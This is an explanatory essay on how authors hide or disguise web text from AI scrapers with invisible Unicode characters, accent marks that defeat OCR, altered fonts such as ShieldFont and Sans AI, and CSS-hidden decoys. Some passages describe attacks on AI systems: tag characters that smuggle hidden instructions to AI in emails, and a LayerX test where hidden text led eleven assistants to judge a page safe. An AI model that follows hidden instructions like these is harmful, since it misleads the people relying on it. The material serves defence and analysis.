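Indic scripts use a mark called a virama to cancel the vowel that a consonant otherwise carries. In Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, a joiner (U+200D) after the virama makes two consonants combine into one shape, and the first word of "Sri Lanka" needs it. The Unicode Consortium says the name is still legible in Sinhala without the space between the words, but that deleting the joiner makes its appearance unacceptable. In the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", a non-joiner does the opposite and keeps two consonants from combining.

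The joiner also combines emoji. A family emoji is a man, a woman and a child with U+200D between them, and software that recognises the sequence draws a single picture. Many profession emoji consist of a person, a joiner and an object.

| Text | Stored code points | What appears after deletion of the joiner or non-joiner |
|---|---|---|
| Persian "a letter" | 0646 0627 0645 0647 **200C** 0627 06CC | "names" |
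| Sinhala "Sri Lanka" | 0DC1 0DCA **200D** 0DBB 0DD3 0020 0DBD 0D82 0D9A 0DCF | The consonants of "Sri" come apart |
| Family | 1F468 **200D** 1F469 **200D** 1F466 | A man, a woman and a boy in a row |
| Farmer | 1F9D1 **200D** 1F33E | A person and a sheaf of rice |

The loss of non-joiners matters to companies that train models as well as to readers. A model trained on Persian text without these characters will learn the wrong spelling as normal and is likely to use it in its answers.

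### Rules that check the neighbouring characters

A program can avoid most of this damage by checking the characters on either side of a joiner before deleting it. The simplest rule keeps U+200C, the non-joiner, only between two letters of a script that uses it. This rule deletes the non-joiner from "lang" + U+200C + "uage", because g and u are Latin letters, and keeps the one in the Persian word for "a letter".

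This rule lets a Persian author hide many non-joiners. Seven letters of the Persian alphabet, including alef, never connect to the letter that follows, so a non-joiner after one of them changes nothing on the screen. An author could hide one after every alef inside a word, and the program would keep them all.

The Unicode Consortium has stricter rules. It wrote them for identifiers, such as user names, but a collector could apply them to ordinary text. They rely on a property that Unicode records for every character, which shows whether it can connect to the one before it, the one after it, both or neither. A program that follows the rules keeps a joiner or non-joiner in three situations:

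- U+200C stands between two letters that would otherwise connect.
- U+200C follows a letter with a virama, and another letter comes next.
- U+200D follows a letter with a virama, and the next character is not a vowel sign.

The table shows how these rules work on seven short sequences.

| Stored characters | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Latin g, U+200C, Latin u | Deleted | Latin letters do not connect in this way |
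| Persian heh, U+200C, alef | Kept | The two letters would otherwise connect |
| Persian alef, U+200C, meem | Deleted | Alef never connects to the next letter |
| Malayalam ka, virama, U+200C, sa | Kept | A virama comes before it and a letter after it |
| Sinhala sha, virama, U+200D, ra | Kept | A virama comes before it and no vowel sign after it |
| Bengali ra, U+200D, virama, ya | Deleted | The joiner comes before the virama |
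| Man emoji, U+200D, woman emoji | Deleted | Emoji are not letters |

The last two deletions are mistakes. Bengali uses that sequence in words borrowed from English, such as "random", and the letters change shape without the joiner. The Unicode Consortium therefore allows more advanced programs to keep joiners in other positions where they normally change how the text looks, including before a virama.

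Emoji need their own rule. The Unicode Consortium (2022), in a draft of its recommendations for identifiers, advises software that accepts emoji to allow U+200D and the other invisible characters they need, but only within defined emoji sequences. In *ContextJ (RFC 5892) is Security Theater*, a discussion among web developers, one participant objected that a similar check on web addresses excludes 1,350 emoji sequences for the sake of a few rare characters. By that participant's count, about a third of all standard emoji contain a joiner.

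Checking the context of joiners takes a little more work than deleting them all. The Unicode Consortium expects the extra work to be insignificant, because joiners are rare and the program examines the neighbouring characters only when it finds one. Joiners are much more common in Persian prose than in user names, but each check still involves only a few characters.

A program that follows the Consortium's rules can still miss hidden characters. Tamil uses a joiner or non-joiner in only one specific case, but the rules allow them in many other positions, and in most of these they make no visible difference. A Tamil author could hide characters there until the collector added a tighter rule for Tamil. Digits leave less room for hidden characters. U+FE0E, a variation selector that requests the plain form of a character instead of its emoji form, may follow any digit in a standard sequence and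 usually changes nothing on the screen.

These exceptions help an author writing in English very little. Latin letters never meet the conditions for keeping a joiner, so the program removes every joiner inside an English word. If the collector's emoji rule is too loose, she could still hide characters next to an emoji, and these might help her trace her text. They would not protect it as ExpShield tries to, because ExpShield depends on splitting words.

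### Invisible characters in other categories

A filter on category Cf misses U+034F, the combining grapheme joiner, and the variation selectors, because Unicode classes them as combining marks. Despite its name, U+034F does not join letters on the screen. It is mainly used for sorting and for controlling the order of accents.

Suppose an author writes "lang" + U+034F + "uage". The program looks up the category of each of the nine code points, finds that the fifth is Mn (nonspacing mark), and keeps that character. The reader sees "language", but the file contains the extra bytes CD 8F between the g and the u.

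Deleting category Mn as well would remove U+034F, but also accents and vowel signs. If a file stores the accent in "café" as a separate code point, the word becomes "cafe". The damage is worse in Hindi, where it can turn one word into another. The word कुल, "total", has two consonants and a vowel sign of category Mn. Without the sign it becomes कल, which means "yesterday" or "tomorrow". Using the default-ignorable property instead avoids this damage, since it covers U+034F but not accents or vowel signs. A collector who uses it still needs the exceptions for Persian, Indic scripts and emoji.

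A filter that keeps only permitted characters can also let invisible ones through. For example, a filter might keep spaces, punctuation and the characters that Unicode allows in identifiers. According to the Unicode Consortium's 2022 draft, those identifier characters include variation selectors, which software normally ignores for display. The draft therefore recommends removing variation selectors separately unless an application needs them.

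No category filter can find a homoglyph, because a Cyrillic а is a lower-case letter just as a Latin a is. A program can instead look for words that mix scripts, such as an English word with one Cyrillic letter. But that check would miss "cope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters that look like c, o, p and e. The Unicode Consortium's security standard has a separate test for such cases, which compares a whole word with look-alikes from another script. In an English chapter, a program could also flag the word because it is Cyrillic.

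### Accents that defeat text recognition

OCR reads only what shows on the page, so *When Vision Fails* attacks it with visible marks called combining diacritics. These are code points that each place an accent, a dot or another small sign on the preceding letter. The paper searches for the most harmful letters and marks with the same evolutionary method as the earlier work on hidden characters. The attack adds at most five marks to each sentence, and they do not need to be stacked.

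The main target was TrOCR, a Microsoft text-recognition model. It made almost no errors on ordinary English sentences, but with up to five added marks, its output differed from the text it received by an average of about 12 character edits. The researchers then put TrOCR in front of two language models, as a developer would to protect them from hidden characters, and attacked the combined systems. They also tested a translator that works directly from pictures of text, and CANINE, a Google model that reads code points instead of subword tokens.

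| System | Score | No added marks | Up to five added marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR and Facebook's English–French translator | Translation quality | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR and IBM's toxicity filter | Percentage correct | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| German–English translator that reads pictures | Translation quality | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, answering questions | Agreement with the correct answer | 67.6 | 5.0 |

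Two marks were enough to make the toxicity filter wrong more often than right, although these were again the most damaging marks the search found for each sentence.

People coped much better. In a survey of 194 people, between 93 and 98 per cent correctly retyped the example sentences without the accents, and most mistakes were confusions such as "tube" for "tub". Between 80 and 99.5 per cent correctly judged whether each of 12 altered sentences was toxic. The survey tested whether people could read the sentences, not whether they noticed the marks, which the researchers acknowledge are visible. A chapter full of these marks would look badly printed.

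The remedy is to delete the code points from U+0300 to U+036F before drawing the text. This range includes all the marks the researchers used, as well as U+034F. They call the deletion a complete remedy, but the range contains only 112 code points, and they count 256 combining marks in Unicode. They chose their marks from those available in one font, Arial Unicode, so a system that draws text with another font might need a longer list. The deletion also removes accents stored as separate code points, as in the "café" example. Where accents matter, the researchers suggest training the model on altered examples instead.

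### Hidden characters as a warning sign

A collector can also use hidden characters as evidence that someone has tampered with a text. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that used invisible characters to disguise words from filters. Microsoft found the campaign with a rule it had written to detect a different attack, in which invisible characters hide instructions to AI systems in emails that look harmless to people.

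The rule searched for tag characters, U+E0000 to U+E007F, many of which are invisible copies of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode originally meant them for labelling the language of a text. The first version of the rule also flagged harmless emails containing the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. The Welsh flag, for example, consists of a black flag followed by tag characters spelling "gbwls" and a closing tag. Deleting every tag character would turn all three flags into the same black flag.

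Microsoft excluded the flags, and the remaining matches came mostly from email-security systems and from researchers testing tag characters. The rule flagged roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026. It flagged more than 1.3 million the next day, over 2.3 million on 11 February, and a peak of 2.37 million on 26 February.

Almost all of these messages offered loans to businesses and came from addresses whose names combined words such as "capital", "funding" and "boost". The senders put U+E0020, an invisible tag space, inside words that a filter might look for, such as between "fun" and "ding" in "funding". They used the character only to split words, as ExpShield does with zero-width characters. The large volumes continued on weekdays until the middle of May. The wider campaign began before the senders started using tag characters and continued after they had largely stopped.

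Inserting tag characters seems to have helped the senders little against Microsoft's filter. Microsoft reports that checks that did not depend on finding these characters, such as those on the reputation of the sender and the links, flagged over 99 per cent of the messages. The figure is Microsoft's own, for a product it sells, and filters with fewer checks may have done worse.

Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match", meaning that a filter should strip or convert invisible characters before it searches for suspicious words. Unicode's standard normalisation forms would not be enough, since they leave tag characters in place. Microsoft also advises treating tag characters as a strong sign of something unusual, except in legitimate uses such as flags. A program that does both should record the tag characters before deleting them, so that the filter can still check for them.

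Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) had already described attackers who inserted invisible characters to break up keywords in an email's subject line or body. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that the 2026 senders used, told Microsoft that its checks give the same result with or without invisible characters, and that it treats heavy use of them as suspicious in itself. Such a service might therefore block a newsletter in which a novelist sends her readers a protected chapter.

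### What a collector may do with a marked page

Web pages are messier than Microsoft's email, and one stray zero-width space or byte order mark proves little. But a collector could flag English pages with more than five hidden characters inside words. ExpShield adds about 400 hidden characters to a 1,000-token page at a budget of 0.4, or roughly one for every two words, and would add about ten at a budget of 0.01.

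An author can hide fewer characters, but that weakens the protection. She can also choose different characters. A zero-width space looks more like an accident, but almost every removal list includes it. A tag character or variation selector may escape a short list, but it has so few uses in English prose that even one inside a word would look deliberate.

The author cannot control what a collector does after finding the hidden characters. If the collector deletes them and keeps the text, she loses all her protection. If the collector discards the page, no model trains on that copy. That suits an author who wants to stay out of training data, but not one who wants a model to learn from her text without reciting it, or one who marked the text to find out later which company used it.

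Discarding a page is the easier choice when it is one of billions and others resemble it. A collector has more reason to clean a page that is hard to replace, such as one from a well-written novel or a specialist's articles. Authors with the most valuable work may therefore be the least likely to have it left out of the collection.

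## Altered fonts and hidden page text as alternatives

Zero-width characters can be removed from a page because the author's words are still in the file. An altered font lets an author keep some or all of her words out of the file. The page's source holds different letters or words, and a font loaded with the page displays them as the originals. Two free tools, ShieldFont and Sans AI, work this way. An author can also mislead a scraper (a program that copies web pages in bulk) by adding extra words among the real ones and using page styling to hide them from readers.

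### How a font can draw other words than the file contains

A font file contains numbered glyphs and two tables that determine which ones software draws. The character map links each code point to a glyph. The substitution table, called GSUB in the common OpenType format, then replaces some glyphs or sequences of glyphs with others. Type designers use it to join f and i, and Arabic fonts need it because a letter's shape depends on its position in the word.

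Normally the character map links U+006F, the letter o, to a round shape, but a designer can link it to any shape. Suppose an author wants her readers to see "old horse". CodeProject describes a way to hide email addresses from crawlers with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. ROT13 turns her two words into "byq ubefr", and she stores those letters in the page. Her font's character map then links each stored letter to the shape of the original one:

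| Stored letter | b | y | q | u | b | e | f | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape drawn | o | l | d | h | o | r | s | e |

The reader sees "old horse", and a scraper that takes the page's source gets "byq ubefr".

The author can produce the same display with the substitution table. This time she stores "old engine" and leaves the character map alone, so the software first picks the ordinary glyphs for "engine". A rule in the table then replaces those six glyphs with a single wide glyph that draws "horse". The rule must also check the neighbouring glyphs, or "engineer" would appear as "horseer". The scraper gets "old engine", and because these are real words, a filter that looks for garbled text is less likely to reject them.

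Word and PDF files can carry their own fonts, so altered fonts also work outside the web. Tritium's *Noroboto* demonstrates a document that looks normal on screen but produces garbled text when someone copies and pastes from it. Tritium built a working version within a few hours with help from ChatGPT.

### ShieldFont

The design studio Seneda & Abrucio made ShieldFont with Playtype, a type foundry in Copenhagen. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* dates the launch to October 2025. Before publishing, a writer runs a program that replaces some of her words with others from a dictionary. If she writes "The knight rode his horse into battle", the page source contains "engine" instead of "horse", and the font's substitution table changes it back to "horse" on the screen.

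The fullest summary of the makers' white paper is Lisickis's *ShieldFont Explained*, published on the site of a company that sells scraping services. The dictionary has about 12,000 pairs of words, and no word belongs to more than one pair. The program swaps each pair in both directions, so an author who writes "engine" gets "horse" in her source. Otherwise the font would display a genuine "engine" as "horse". The program leaves articles, pronouns, prepositions and all forms of "be", "have" and "do" unchanged. It replaces about a quarter of all words, or nearly half of those that carry meaning.

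The two words in a pair must also fit in the same places in a sentence. According to SoylentNews' *Open source project fools AI scrapers with poisoned font*, the font's makers sorted words into about 250 groups by part of speech, number, type of meaning and similar features. A plural abstract noun about communication, for example, can replace only another noun of that kind. The sentence "good luck reading this, you useless robot" becomes "good comfort reading this, you yellow barrier".

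The result doesn't always read smoothly. ShieldFont's *Live demo* shows a short essay whose source contains "beefed microwaving" where the visible text presumably has something like "stopped doing". The source also contains "a overview", because the program changed the noun but left the article. A collector could look for pages with many such errors.

The makers wanted the altered text to get through the quality filters that companies apply to training data. Some of these filters use a small language model to score how unnatural a page's text is. An early dictionary raised the score by 1,076 per cent, and the filters rejected every page. The released dictionary raises it by 121 per cent, below the roughly 150 per cent at which the tested filters reject a page. But TechSpot reports that only about one in ten passages that would have passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, which selects educational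 text, still passed after being altered.

Rejection may suit a novelist, but it fits the makers' aim less well. They chose word swaps over scrambling on the grounds that collectors drop scrambled pages. All these figures come from the makers, who say they do not claim the text will pass the filters or damage a model that trains on it.

A model can still learn a good deal from the pages that get through. In the makers' tests, between 31.1 and 55.8 per cent of passages no longer made the same claim as the original, so between 44 and 69 per cent still did. ShieldFont does more against word-for-word copying. If it replaced a quarter of the words at random, the chance that ten words in a row would stay intact would be

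$$0.75^{10}\approx 0.056$$

or about 6 per cent.

### Reversing ShieldFont

The font has to reach the reader's browser, so anyone can download it. A program can then read its substitution table, rebuild the list of word pairs and restore the original words in the page's source. The makers tried this on their own font and recovered every pair correctly. They told Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* that ShieldFont is "not unbreakable", and they acknowledge that someone who targets a particular website could reverse its mapping.

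The problem is broader than ShieldFont's makers admit. ShieldFont comes with three dictionaries, so a collector who has decoded three font files can clean every site that uses the standard version. An author can create a private mapping with the makers' font builder, and a collector then has to download her font as well. But the same program can read the new font, and needs to do so only once per mapping.

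Seneda & Abrucio reply that scrapers cannot know in advance which sites use ShieldFont or which mapping they use. This protection, like that of zero-width characters, depends on collectors not checking for it. Lisickis reports that ShieldFont's makers examined six published data pipelines, including FineWeb, C4 and the Pile, and found that all of them extracted text from stored page source without opening it in a browser. The makers also cite one month of traffic data from one network, in which OpenAI's crawler made 569 million requests and Anthropic's made 370 million, and neither ran the pages' JavaScript.

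Opening the page in a browser doesn't restore the words either, because the font changes only how the text looks, and the browser's copy still contains "engine". The collector also has to run OCR on an image of the page. ShieldFont's makers warn that it may not work against Apple's crawler and Google's Gemini, which render whole pages.

### What ShieldFont costs readers

Other programs read the page's source too. Posch (2026) notes in *ShieldFont* that search engines receive the decoys, so a page can turn up in searches for words its readers never see. Translation software translates the decoys, and a search within the page for a visible word may find nothing. Copied text contains the decoys, or a notice if the author turns on that option. Posch therefore recommends ShieldFont for archives and essays that don't depend on search traffic. The author also has to check her RSS feed, the list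 of posts that readers follow with other software, because most platforms build it from the original text, which reveals the hidden words.

Altered fonts also cause trouble for people who use their own fonts. One of Posch's readers objected that anyone who makes the browser use a fixed font sees the corrupted text. When ShieldFont's font fails to load, it replaces the decoys with a notice, which includes instructions for people with a custom font to uncover the original words first.

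Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, present a harder problem. They read the page's source, so they would read out a fluent but wrong version of the essay. ShieldFont's makers first hid the protected passages from screen readers and offered the real text only through an optional test feature, which they later turned on by default. The page now contains the original words in encrypted form, and a button makes the browser solve a mathematical puzzle to unlock them. The makers set the puzzle to take 14 seconds on a slow device, and it takes about 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer. The button doesn't work without JavaScript.

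A scraper can press the same button. At 2.5 seconds each, a million protected passages would take one desktop computer about 29 days, or 29 computers one day. The makers explain that a longer puzzle would not help, because collectors would switch to OCR, while people who use screen readers, who face the same puzzle, would have to wait longer. Reece (2026), a blogger, calls the font clever but objects that people shouldn't make the web worse to fight AI.

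### Sans AI

RMIT University in Melbourne, the Australian Writers' Guild and the advertising agency TBWA released the font Sans AI in December 2026. It changes every letter instead of some of the words. Creative Bloq's *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots* (2026) explains that the tool replaces each character with a random code, which only that document's copy of the font can display correctly. The letters are as wide as Courier's, the usual typeface for film scripts, so a script keeps its line breaks and page count.

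To apply the Sans AI font in the Chrome browser, an author selects text, right-clicks and chooses "Obscure with Sans AI", according to Punto Informatico's *Sans AI, il font che rende i testi illeggibili all'intelligenza artificiale*. A separate converter handles PDF files. CNews' *Разработан бесплатный шрифт, который не могут прочитать нейросети* (2026) reports that web pages load the font from a server, while PDFs contain it.

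GSMinfo's *Люди читають, а ШІ бачить нісенітницю* describes a trial by the technology news site The Register in which a short phrase became about 32,000 characters, far more than replacing each letter with a code would require. Most of them could be a font file written out as text, though GSMinfo does not explain the figure.

The output also includes a plain English notice that the author has not given permission for AI use, ending with the words "Protected with Sans AI". The notice may help an author show that a company ignored her wishes, but it also makes the treated pages easy to find, since a collector only has to search for that phrase.

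### What is left in a stored copy

Bledsoe (2026) uses the font he describes in *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI* for the article itself. In a plain-text copy of the page, the notice is legible, but the protected paragraphs contain only spaces, a little punctuation, direction marks (including the right-to-left control U+202E) and five kinds of invisible characters: the joiner, the non-joiner, the word joiner, the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F) and an invisible separator (U+2063).

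Enough of these characters could encode the article, but there are too few here. They come in groups about as long as English words, which suggests roughly one for each missing letter. There are only five kinds, so one character can distinguish only five letters, and even a pair has only 25 combinations, one short of the alphabet. The characters are therefore probably filler, and the letters were probably lost when a program converted the page to text. Sans AI may store letters as private-use characters, which have no standard meaning in Unicode and which some programs delete. This is an inference from one copy of one page, and the makers' public description does not settle it.

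If a collector deletes every default-ignorable character from the stored copy, only the notice, spaces and punctuation remain, and no program can recover the article from them. Doing the same to the live page removes only the filler, because the letters are presumably still there as random codes.

It would also leave the letters in the wrong order, as with the reversed account number. If the page stores "horse" as five codes after U+202E, a collector who deletes that mark and then looks up the codes in the font gets "esroh".

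The collector also has to find out which letter each code stands for. The font's character map links the code to a glyph, but the glyph is only an outline, and its name or number may not identify the letter. A program can draw each glyph once and recognise the letter, or compare the glyph with the outlines in another copy of Sans AI. The font has only 395 characters, so this takes little work. Each document needs a new lookup because its codes are different, but one program could handle all of them as long as the letter shapes stay the same. If every letter keeps one code throughout a document, a program could decode a long chapter from letter frequencies, without the font.

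RMIT presents the tool as a defence against large-scale passive scraping and accepts that text-recognition software can read the text. Punto Informatico points out that the announcement does not explain the effect on screen readers. If they receive what Bledsoe's stored copy contains, a blind visitor hears the notice but none of the article. GSMinfo adds that copying, search and translation may suffer. A search engine gets even less of the original text than it does from a ShieldFont page, which keeps about three quarters of the words in place.

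### Text hidden by page styling

Web pages come with style rules that set the colour, size and position of their elements and can also hide them. The following source shows a reader only "old horse":

```html
<style>.k { display: none }</style>
old <span class="k">banana</span> horse
```

A scraper that removes the tags and ignores the style rule gets "old banana horse". An author can also make the decoy white on a white background, shrink it to one pixel or place it off the screen. Liu and colleagues used hidden words in several versions of ExpShield to interfere with memorising.

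Website operators use the same technique to trap crawlers. The internet company Cloudflare announced a tool for this in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025). The tool adds invisible links to a customer's pages, and these lead crawlers that ignore instructions into a set of AI-generated pages. AI Productivity's *Miasma Traps AI Scrapers in Infinite Loops of Poisoned Content* describes a similar free program, which hides its links with `display: none` and marks them so that screen readers skip them too.

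A collector can remove hidden words by opening the page in a browser that runs without a window and reading the displayed text instead of the source. The browser applies the style rules to work out which elements to draw, so the displayed text leaves out "banana". The browser's ordinary function for reading this text drops elements with `display: none` but keeps white or tiny text, so the collector's program needs further checks on colour, size and position. For a simple page, a collector may not need a browser, because a program can look for `display: none` in the source and the style sheet.

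Once the program removes the decoys, the author's text is complete, as it is after stripping zero-width characters. However, rendering the page is slower than reading its source, and many pipelines for training data skip that step.

### Tests by outsiders

There is some independent evidence that these methods mislead programs, but it concerns finished AI systems that read a page, not models that train on it. Lisickis describes a March 2026 test in which the security company LayerX combined a cipher font with styling that shrank decoy text to one pixel, so that people saw one message while AI assistants received another. Eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, judged the page safe. LayerX was testing an attack, so the result also shows how a fraudster could use such fonts.

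A small personal experiment, *How I Rickrolled an AI*, hid false statements about a historian called "R. Astley" in a web page. An online summariser repeated them as fact, and they made up 25 per cent of its summary. ChatGPT recognised the name as a joke about a pop song. It might have missed a less famous false fact, so the comparison is weak evidence of which program is more careful with hidden text.

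### Comparison with zero-width characters

| | What a scraper obtains | What undoing it takes | Whether one undoing serves many sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | All the author's words, some of them split | Deleting a list of code points | Yes |
| Hidden page styling | All the author's words, mixed with decoys | Working out which elements the reader sees | Mostly, though unusual ways of hiding text need extra checks |
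| ShieldFont | About three quarters of the words, with decoys for the rest | Reading the font's word pairs, or OCR | Yes for the three standard dictionaries; a private mapping must be read separately |
| Sans AI | Random codes or blanks, and a notice | Reading the document's font and direction marks, or OCR | The program can be reused, but each document has its own codes |

Zero-width characters don't break screen readers or most translation, although they can hinder search. They also stay in text when it is copied. The instructions for *AI Shield*, a plugin that inserts invisible characters into WordPress sites, tell users to check that it works by pasting a post into a website that reveals the characters.

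Text hidden with `display: none` usually causes readers little trouble, because screen readers skip it and browsers don't copy it. White text on a white background is worse, since a screen reader will read it aloud and a search engine may index it. Both fonts cause more trouble because every tool that works from the source gets the wrong words or none.

The methods also differ in how easily a collector can restore the original text from a stored page. A copy that uses ShieldFont's standard dictionaries is as easy to restore as one with zero-width characters, because the fonts are public. Restoring text from Sans AI's codes is harder without the document's font, and if the collector's software has also deleted the codes, the collector must return to the live page.

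The author can lose her text in the same way. CNews reports that removing the Chrome extension deletes all the data it has generated, so she needs to keep an ordinary copy.
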